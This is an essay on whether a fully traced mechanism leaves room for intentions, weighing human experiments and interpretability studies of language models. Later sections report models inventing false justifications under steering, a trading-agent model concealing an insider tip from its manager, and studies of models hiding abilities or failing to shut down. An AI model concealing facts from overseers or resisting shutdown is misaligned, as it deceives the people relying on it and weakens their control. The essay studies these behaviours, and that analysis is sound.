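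The philosopher Richard Swinburne has raised a more general difficulty for anyone who uses such experiments to argue that intentions do nothing. Libet had to rely on volunteers to tell him when they felt the urge to move. We normally trust such reports because we assume that people had the experience, remember it and intend to report it truthfully, and that this is why they say what they say. If intentions never affected what anyone said, we would lose that reason for trusting the reports, and we need them to measure the gap between the brain activity and the urge. In the experiment by Gavenas and colleagues, participants answered even the question "Were you preparing to move?" by deliberately pressing a key.

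An epiphenomenalist can reply that if one brain state produces both the experience and the report, the report can be reliable in the way a barometer is. But we know barometers are reliable because we can also observe the weather. Nobody can check a volunteer's experience without relying on something she says or does, so the epiphenomenalist has to assume that the experience and the report go together.

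Swinburne's argument has less force against the more modest claim that the volunteer's urge to move came too late to start the movement. A researcher can argue this while accepting that she intends to answer truthfully and that this intention has effects. Recordings alone can't settle whether the urge started the movement, because that is a question about causes. Surgeons can produce an urge to move by stimulating the frontal or parietal cortex, which is some evidence that activity there can cause the urge. To find out whether the early activity also causes the movement, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the person still moved. They can already do this kind of experiment on the internal activity of language models.

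## Decisions read inside language models before they are written

A language model comes closer than any brain to the case of the woman whom the technician can scan completely. The model is a program that processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, its layers compute a series of lists of numbers, and the last list gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who runs an openly published model on their own computer can save all these numbers. They can also save the random numbers used to pick tokens, which are the only source of chance, and rerun the model from any point in the text.

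In practice, tiny rounding differences may still change a close choice. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) replayed a model's reasoning without changing anything, and the next possible answer the model named was the same 99.75% of the time. Nobody could run this test on the woman, because she can't be returned to 7:59.

Yet a complete recording explains very little. The model that Han and colleagues replayed, Qwen3.5-4B, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 2,560 numbers for every token. Five hundred tokens of text therefore produce about 41 million numbers, not counting the steps inside each layer. Engineers trained the model on text instead of programming it line by line, so nobody chose what any of the numbers would stand for. Like the technician with an undecoded scan, someone with the recording has everything that led to the next word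 but can't tell which numbers influenced it, or what would have happened if they had been different.

### Probes and steering

To find the relevant numbers, researchers train a probe. Suppose they have recorded a model handling thousands of requests, and it looked something up for only some of them. For each request, the probe multiplies each number that one layer produced at one moment by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the weights until the score tends to be high when the model went on to look something up and low when it didn't. The researchers then test the probe on recordings not used in training.

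A successful probe shows that the numbers carry information about what the model will do, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether changing the numbers changes what the model does. Researchers average the lists from the cases where the model looked something up and subtract the average of the lists from the other cases, which gives a direction, **v**. While the model runs, they replace its current list **h** with **h** + α**v**. A positive α pushes the model towards looking things up and a negative α pushes it away, with a stronger push the further α is from zero.

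Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The models had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a function that checks the weather. Each request came with a list of tools, and sometimes the right choice was to answer directly, ask for more information or say that none of the tools would help. The requests came from two standard tests, When2Call and BFCL.

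Before either model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was over 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and over 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model goes on to call a tool than to a random case in which it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If every tool call scored 0.4 and everything else scored 0.2, the AUROC would be 1, but predicting a tool call only when the score reached 0.5 would miss all of them.

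The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model less certain for a while. But the probe reads the numbers for only one token, so it may have missed information held at other tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes of this kind did little better than chance at predicting a model's answer partway through its reasoning, while probes that combined the numbers from all the tokens so far did well.

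The probe made the same prediction before the reasoning as at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the first prediction was a misreading or the model's decision changed.

"Before reasoning" here means before *written* reasoning. By then the model had already passed the whole request and the list of tools through all its layers. If it can detect that no listed tool fits the request, it may already have done so. The early choice is therefore no more thoughtless than the woman's decision to make tea after looking round the kitchen. The probe might also be detecting something other than a choice. If it detected only whether a suitable tool was on the list, it would still predict tool calls well, just as an empty tea caddy predicts that the woman won't fill the kettle.

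### Changing the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models on 100 new requests for each combination of model, test and direction. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed under the strongest steering.

| Model | Test | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
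| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

They summarise the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, they pushed the models by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, taken from a set of true-or-false logic problems. This changed none of the choices, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the models.

A state that predicts what a model will do, and that changes the model's behavior when altered, behaves as an intention should if intentions affect what we do. If the technician found such a state in the woman's brain, it would be evidence that she had an intention, whereas people fear that a complete trace would show intentions to be an illusion.

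The experiment doesn't show that the model's state just before the reasoning fixed its choice. The researchers calculated the direction from that moment, but they applied the push while the model processed the request and while it wrote everything that followed.

Qwen3-4B was also harder to steer when it didn't write out any reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push changed 18% and 29% of its choices without written reasoning, compared with 49% and 62% when it reasoned first. We wouldn't expect such a large difference if the model had already made its choice and the reasoning had no effect on it. The push may work partly by changing what the model writes, which then affects what it does, or its effect may add up over more tokens.

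Finally, changing a belief can also change an action. If the woman came to believe she was out of tea, she would no longer fill the kettle. The steering direction contains every average difference between the two kinds of case, which may include whether the model represents a suitable tool as available. Steering along it might therefore alter something more like a belief about the tools than an intention to use one.

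Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of this in a similar experiment. They asked five other models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism, and looked for a direction that predicted the answer. The words this direction made most likely tended to be general concepts like "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". A judgment like this settles most of a factual question, but judging that a tool would work still leaves open whether to use it.

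### Early answers that can still change

How early a model's answer becomes predictable depends on how much reasoning the task requires. Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer, stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately, and had another language model read the text so far and report whether it pointed to an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods did well from the start, while the model reading the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

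Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast between easier and harder questions was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. One question was what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and both the text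 and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Its answer stayed the same throughout in 97.7% of cases when it had to pick one tool from a set, but in only 19.4% of mathematical problems with numerical answers. Similarly, the probes used by Cox and colleagues worked least well on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

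The title of the paper by Datta and colleagues goes further than this evidence. If we interrupt the woman at 7:50 and make her choose between tea and coffee, she will name one, but she may not have settled on it. We also can't tell whether the model kept an answer to the end until we have seen the rest of its reasoning. A juror may leave the trial with the same opinion she had after the opening speeches, even though the evidence could have changed her mind. Stopping Qwen3-4B early to save about 500 tokens also reduced its accuracy by up to 2%, and saving 1,000 tokens on the numerical problems reduced it by roughly 4%.

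Cox and colleagues tested more directly whether early answers were settled. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. On the anachronism questions, the answer changed in 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the model. When they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, it changed in 52% to 78%. The models didn't need their reasoning to reach these answers, but bad reasoning could still change them. People also give up intentions when they learn something new, so the models may still have settled on an answer early. But an answer we can predict in advance can still change.

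In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four models requests that tested, for example, whether they would refuse to help with something harmful or side with a user who had behaved badly. They ran each request ten times. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23% to 88% of the requests led to different outcomes on different runs. The model's internal state after reading the request was the same every time, so in these cases it didn't determine what the model would do. It may still have strongly favoured one outcome in some of them, since one different outcome in ten was enough to count.

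In one example, a model complied in seven of ten continuations when its reasoning started with "Okay" and in four of ten when it started with "Alright". It would be odd for a decision based on reasons to depend on the opening word, but with so few continuations, the difference could easily be luck.

Kortukov and colleagues then trained probes to predict, after each sentence, how likely the behaviour was. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared in the text, were much worse at predicting it early on. The researchers conclude that models represent future behaviour differently from past behaviour, and they say the forward-looking states capture "the model's intentions". That is too strong as a general description, because a state that makes compliance 70% likely is a leaning, like the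 early activity in Soon's scans.

The researchers also used the probes to control the models, by generating several next sentences and keeping the one with the most favourable probe score. In one model, this raised the rate of choosing smaller, immediate rewards from 46% to 89%, or lowered it to 5%. But they only selected among sentences and never altered the model's internal state directly. The result is therefore further evidence that the probes predict behaviour well, but it doesn't show that the states they measure cause that behaviour.

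*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes what may be a leaning that a language model later overcame. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Jo then tried to read the recommendation just before it appeared, using a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. The second model read "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". Six runs are very few, and a reading taken just before Qwen3-8B recommends driving should show "drive" if it shows a decision. The second model's readings also depended on how the question was worded. In 16 runs where the recommendation to walk was already in the numbers it was given, it found that recommendation only twice when Jo asked what answer Qwen3-8B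 would give, but 11 times when Jo asked whether the answer would be "walk" or "drive".

### A decision or just the next word

A model has to prepare each word before writing it, so a probe that seems to have found a decision may have found only the next word. Han and colleagues separated the two by looking at moments when a model was about to mention a possible answer that it would later reject. They trained one probe to predict the answer it was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. On a set of artificial reasoning problems, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

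They also took the model's internal state from just before it mentioned one possible answer and copied it to the point just before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the first answer instead 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. A technician who checked only which answer the model mentioned next might think he had found and altered a decision.

However, the results were very different when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with a probe that combined information from many tokens. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and the probe could often read the final answer before the model had mentioned any options. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was reading what the model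 would choose and not simply which answer was right. Han and colleagues changed the model, the questions and the probe all at once, so they can't say which change made the difference.

### Rhymes planned ahead

Poetry is a clearer case of a model preparing for something several words away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" and second with "rabbit". The second line has to make sense as well as rhyme. Anthropic's researchers guessed at first that Claude wrote the second line word by word, without much forethought.

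*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, internal features representing possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one rhyming word and activated the feature for another word, the model wrote a line that led to the new word. Making the same change at other points had no effect.

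An internal state that represents a coming rhyme is more like an intention than a prediction of the next word is, because it also shapes the words before the rhyme. In the same way, a woman who intends to make tea at eight checks for milk beforehand. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if an internal state helps to cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this requirement in simple sentences. For example, a feature for "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing such features changed what the model wrote. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

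Other models may carry information that predicts the coming rhyme without using it to produce the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three. But when they replaced the internal states there with states from other runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information.

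*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. This needn't contradict Ma and Rui, partly because the effect depends on where steering is applied. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B, for instance, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering may also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. It can show that a state can change what a model does, but researchers also need to test whether the state has that effect without steering.

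### The reasons a model writes down

When steering changes a model's choice, its written reasons often change to fit. In an example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that the tool couldn't play music and told the user so. When steered strongly towards calling a tool, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the available function was the volume control, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. It then set the volume, which didn't play the song.

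Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had justified the call by inventing facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, they judged that its reasoning had raised a problem and dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering the model away from tools more often led to long hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model would normally have searched at once, but with steering it questioned whether it needed the name of the state and then asked the user for more details.

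Cox and colleagues also found that steered models invented premises. One justified a wrong answer about sport by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. But sometimes the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. In one case, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. The steering must have affected this answer without acting through the written reasons. It may have acted directly on the words of the answer, since Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote them.

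They had almost no success steering a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, even on anachronism questions, where the probe predicted its answers well. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their own steering experiments because its design calls for a different technique, so the steering method may explain the poor results.

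These written reasons are misreports because they leave out the researchers' steering, which made the difference. The reasons a model gives without steering may still be true. Without it, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play "Baby Shark" because it had no function for playing music, and this may well have been why it didn't call a tool. Researchers could test this by adding a function that plays songs and seeing whether the model calls it.

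## What a trace would have to show for there to be no intention

Suppose the technician scanned the woman at 7:59 and found a radio receiver where her brain should be. He would have good reason to doubt that she intended to make tea. If he found an ordinary brain and followed its activity all the way to her hand, he would have no such reason. Yet either trace could be complete and let him predict that she would fill the kettle. Some discoveries about the inside of a person or a machine do count against an intention, but because of what the trace contains, since a trace could be made in both cases.

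### A table of stored replies

Ned Block's conversation machine, which critics used against Dennett, is the best-known example of a discovery that would count against there being an intention. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) explains how it would work. Programmers collect every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

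The list would be finite but enormous. Block estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He only needs the machine to be conceivable, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to anything. He thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

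Intentions differ from intelligence here. If the machine prints "I'm about to put the kettle on", the programmer who wrote that line intended to write what Aunt Bertha would say, but nobody intended to put a kettle on.

The machine has no single state that functions as an intention. If the woman in the kitchen settles on coffee instead of tea, that one change makes her stop looking for tea bags, reach for a different tin and give a different answer when someone asks what she is making. In the machine, every reply is a separate entry. If the technician changed "tea" to "coffee" in one reply, the machine would still output its question about where the tea bags were, unless he found and changed that entry too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar point about lies. Someone who knew the facts could spot a false answer in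 such a table, but no probe could learn to detect lies from the machine's internals, because the entries for lies would presumably have nothing in common.

Block allows that intelligent beings could work differently from us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". One reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's inner processes don't matter and that its linguistic behaviour shows it lacks intelligence. If that is right, no discovery about the inside could count against intelligence. On Block's view some discoveries could, but merely finding a mechanism inside would not.

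### A body moved from elsewhere

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars controlling a human body that has no brain. Byrne reports in *Interpretivism* that the computer holds a vast list of statements about what a typical person would do, given her past and what is now affecting her senses. The body therefore behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

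In this example, the orders come from far away, and the computer that sends them works from a list. Byrne argues that the distance is irrelevant, since shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. Likewise, if surgeons moved the woman's brain into the next room and connected it to her nerves by radio, it seems she could still fill the kettle because she wanted tea. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable in any case, but if it is correct, it is correct because the computer works from a list, which makes the marionette a version of Block's machine with a body.

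The case would be different if a living Martian moved the body with levers. The Martian would intend each movement, just as the technician would intend the movements of Malcolm's running boy if he controlled them. We could test this by asking what would have stopped the body from filling the kettle. If the answer is always that the Martian would have had to change its mind, the body has no intention of its own. Byrne notes that the Martians might themselves be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians. Tracing the control back shows who intends a movement only if it leads to someone whose own states produce it.

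Outside influence doesn't by itself make a person a marionette. A friend might make the woman want tea by describing a good cup of it. If that desire then guides her actions in the usual way, so that she uses a saucepan when the kettle leaks, she still intends to make tea.

### A reason made up afterwards

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%.

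The researchers called this choice blindness. Many people explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't have been his reason. In a later study, Hall, Johansson and colleagues offered 180 supermarket shoppers a choice between two jams or two teas, and secretly swapped the contents before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod, they detected no more than half.

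A complete trace would show, better than an interview could, that the man was wrong about his reason but did choose a face. Before he pointed, nothing in his brain that responded to earrings would have influenced the choice. After the swap, his brain would have responded to the earrings in the photograph he was holding.

The experiments also cast some doubt on ordinary explanations. People described the swapped photographs with about as much confidence and detail as the ones they had chosen, so they may sometimes make up reasons even when nobody has swapped anything. However, they had only just seen the faces, and nothing else they planned to do depended on the choice. The woman in the kitchen has already checked the milk and found the tea bags, so if someone handed her a cup of coffee at 8:05 and asked why she had made it, she would probably say that she hadn't.

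### A secret number that was never there

Language models can report a choice they never made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

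One might think that the model had chosen a different option each time and kept it to itself. We can rule this out by running the same game repeatedly:

1. A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Every run has the same text up to "DONE", so every run is in the same state at that point.
2. If that state contained a choice of option 7, it would contain the same choice in every run.
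3. The next question is also the same in every run, so the model gives each possible answer the same probability every time.
4. The program then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. One run gives 7 and another gives 3.

The runs first differ at the random pick, so neither can have had its own number before then. A wide spread of answers is also good evidence that the model had no number at all, rather than that it had settled on 7 in every run and sometimes slipped, because models that have a number report it reliably. When Shkolnikov told the models at the start that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also gave the correct value of their secret option in all 160 cases when asked for it directly.

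If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would name the same number every time. This would look like a memory, but it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the number earlier, because the question is part of what it processes before answering. The model may lean towards 7 only when someone asks.

Shkolnikov had the program pick a number at random and added it to the record of the game. The models then kept to that number about 99% of the time. When asked why they had chosen it, they gave a reason for that number, much as the man gave a reason for the face in his hand. When the instructions supplied both a number and a reason in advance, the models gave that reason.

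This test works only because researchers can rerun a language model from the same state, but they can do that just as easily in the games where the model does have a number. In the early-decision experiments, researchers also traced a model's activity, and they found that probes could predict its use of a tool before it wrote any reasoning.

### Four mistakes about deception

Shkolnikov is mainly interested in whether language models deceive people intentionally. He describes a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the device trades and then denies having done so. Someone who looked only at those cases might call the device a liar, although nothing in it connects the denial with the trade. He names four mistakes that researchers can make about language models for similar reasons.

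| Mistake | What researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice | It had made that choice before they asked |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | It favoured the false answer over the true one |
| Utility misattribution | The model favours a false answer | It does so because misleading someone would bring an advantage |
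| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads someone to achieve a goal | It came up with the goal or the strategy itself |

To demonstrate selection misattribution, he showed the models a log of twenty events at a plant and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The models usually gave the true answer a higher probability, but a random pick can still produce the false one unintentionally, as an elbow can knock the tap. Where the settings left a false answer possible (123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen), about one answer in five was false.

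Utility misattribution is harder to rule out, because the researcher has to show that the effect on the listener matters. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, learned behavior seems more likely.

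Shkolnikov ran a similar test on Gemma and Qwen. Each model played a trading program called Alpha, which had acted on a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asked whether it had known about the merger in advance. The share of probability that went to concealing the tip was higher when Amy had no other source of information than when she already knew, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Neither answer affected the profits. So what the model was inclined to tell Amy depended on what she knew, which could not be true of a device that tossed a coin.

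The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A follow-up that varied what Amy knew and whether she would read the report didn't establish that the models were responding to how much they could change her mind. The experiment is therefore some evidence of a tendency to conceal things from people who don't already know them, but it isn't clear evidence of an intention to deceive Amy.

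To study where a strategy comes from, Shkolnikov told the models to protect the trade's gains and explained that an honest report would forfeit them. In another version, he also told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that instruction raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, far more than the goal and motive did on their own.

### Whose objective it was

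Shkolnikov reserves the word "agency" for behaviour that comes from an objective belonging to the system itself. So even when a model conceals something because of the effect on the listener, he asks whose objective it is pursuing. In his experiments, the objective could always have come from the instructions, the training data or the software that runs the model, and he knows of no experiment that has ruled these out.

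He tried to separate the character's goal from the model's by saying that Alpha was fictional and that the model would receive its own score. Both goals affected the answers, but the score had a larger effect, about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. He treats this result as exploratory, and it can't show that either goal originated in the model, because the instructions supplied both the score and Alpha's profits.

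But an intention can have an outside source. A waiter who brings tea because a customer ordered it intends to bring tea. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from the system or from elsewhere. The woman's liking for tea also came from her parents, the shops near her house and her biology. If an objective belonged to someone only when nothing outside her explained it, nobody would have one.

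It matters more whether the supposed objective explains what the system does. In Shkolnikov's example, someone who reads out a script without knowing that it is misleading intends to read it but not to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov also found that telling Alpha to maximise its returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma when concealment protected the gains, as one would expect, but also by 3 points when concealment *lost* the gains. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been settled on making money, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. This would count against an intention to maximise returns, except that the models often failed checks on whether they had understood the payoffs.

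### Opening a person's head

People often say that a language model can't intend anything because anyone who opens it will find only arithmetic. The trouble with this argument is that it applies to people as well:

1. If a mechanism that an observer can open and follow rules out intentions, it rules them out in anything that has such a mechanism.
2. With a good enough scanner, a human brain would be such a mechanism.
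3. So either people have no intentions, or an open mechanism doesn't rule them out.

List makes a similar argument, quoting Dennett's remark that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If people can choose what to do even though their parts are mindless, then having mindless parts doesn't prove that a machine can't choose.

Rosenberg would accept that people have no intentions, and so would Malcolm if the mechanism explained every movement. A dualist would reject the second premise. The argument removes one bad reason for treating machines and people differently, but it gives us no reason to credit any particular machine with intentions, since a toaster's mechanism is open to inspection too.

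It doesn't remove Block's reason, because brains probably don't contain tables of stored replies. Block isn't sure what he would say if they did, but he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent after all, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block thinks there is overwhelming evidence against the idea that we work from a table, both from common sense and from experiments in psychology. Finding one in the woman's head would be an extraordinary discovery, whereas everyone already expects to find neurons there.

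### List's test and the chess computer

List proposes that we judge people and AI systems by the same three conditions. Each must be an *intentional agent* that acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, meaning it could do different things. And it must have *causal control*, meaning its own intentional states make the difference to what it does. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who hurts someone doesn't.

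List offers this as a test for free will. The second condition matters mainly for free will, while the first and third also bear on whether a system has intentions that have any effect. To apply the test, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see the system as meeting the conditions. List does not require the system to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because he dislikes it, but he still chooses his drink.

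List thinks we would be reading too much into a simple chess computer if we called it a chooser. The computer considers every legal move and makes the one its scoring formula rates highest, which looks like choosing. But we can also describe it as a device with a rule that leads from each position on the board to exactly one next position. This description explains its play equally well without mentioning choice, and is simpler by some standards. For people, explanations that leave out choice are often unavailable. The same might be true of an AI system if it were so complex that explaining it without mentioning intentions was "practically infeasible".

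That last phrase causes a problem, because if researchers learned to explain everything a language model does from its internal activity, the model would apparently stop being a chooser without having changed. The woman would likewise lose her intentions when the technician finished his scan. List can avoid this because he treats a good explanation in terms of choices as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. A second, mechanical explanation needn't cancel that evidence. But then the mechanical explanation of the chess computer shouldn't count against its agency either.

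The way the computer works gives us a better reason for caution. List's rule, written out in full, would be a table like Block's, with an entry for every position. A real chess program works out where each move might lead and compares the results, instead of storing that table. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring formula to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation.

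So the program may well have something like a goal. But an intention is a state of being settled on something, and a program that starts a new search every turn isn't settled on anything beyond its next move. Smith and colleagues describe a program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. Its opponent can exploit this habit, even though nothing in the program has to represent discovered attacks, because each one may arise separately from the search. If a program stored a plan to attack on one side of the board and used it to narrow its later searches, we would have more reason to say it had an intention, even if we could easily follow its calculations.

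### Aboutness on loan

John Searle would say that none of this gives a computer intentions. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself in a room, using an English rulebook to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His replies satisfy the people outside who pass in questions, but he understands no Chinese. He thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. Its symbols seem to be about things only because the people who program and use it take them that way. Searle later argued more generally that a program is defined by the form of its symbols alone, while minds have content of their own.

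The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it to mean milk. If the states inside a language model are like that, the state that Anthropic's researchers identified with a coming rhyme is about the word "rabbit" only for the researchers. It then wouldn't be an intention, because an intention has to be about something in its own right.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't depend on whether a system can be predicted or inspected. Searle thinks brains produce minds through their biology, so a complete trace of the woman's brain would not make him doubt that she wants tea. On his view, a computer would still have only borrowed aboutness even if nobody could predict what it would do.

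Whether the objection succeeds depends on how anything comes to be about something. The woman also learned the word "milk" from other people, so learning from others can't disqualify the model. But unlike a model that only processes text, she can look in the fridge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses Jumbly Grindrod's proposal to apply Ruth Millikan's theory of language to these models. On this theory, words are about things because of the functions they serve, and a model's words can serve such functions if it produces them by using a match between its internal states and the world. Freire and colleagues reply that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model does so intentionally or has any mental states. They are right that more is needed, since the technician's printout is also about a kettle and has no mental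 states.

### Clever Hans

At the start of the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans stamped out the answers to sums. Investigators later found that his trainer unknowingly let out a breath when Hans reached the right number. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) sees a similar danger in research on whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a "sentence" of sixteen signs, his longest, which amounted to repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace recorded all his team's sessions with Nim and found that the trainers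 had been prompting him without knowing it.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise work on scheming in AI models for relying on anecdotes, for lacking control conditions and clear theories, and for describing models as if they had beliefs and desires when the results don't justify it. In one study, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly and then reported that the models could hide their abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions. In others, researchers told a model both to finish a task and to shut itself down, and sometimes it didn't shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with harmless content, such as two contradictory hints about which dessert to recommend. They also compare models to actors, since someone who plays a gangster convincingly, even in improvised scenes, hasn't shown that he wants to hurt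 anybody.

The objections to Hans the horse and Nim the chimpanzee are objections to the evidence. Hans was discredited when people discovered that his stamping depended on the trainer's breath and not on the sum. A full account of how his brain moved his leg would not have discredited him, since everyone already knew he had a brain. He may still have intended to earn a reward. Terrace found that Nim was not forming sentences by keeping a more complete record, which could have supported the opposite conclusion if Nim had been forming them.

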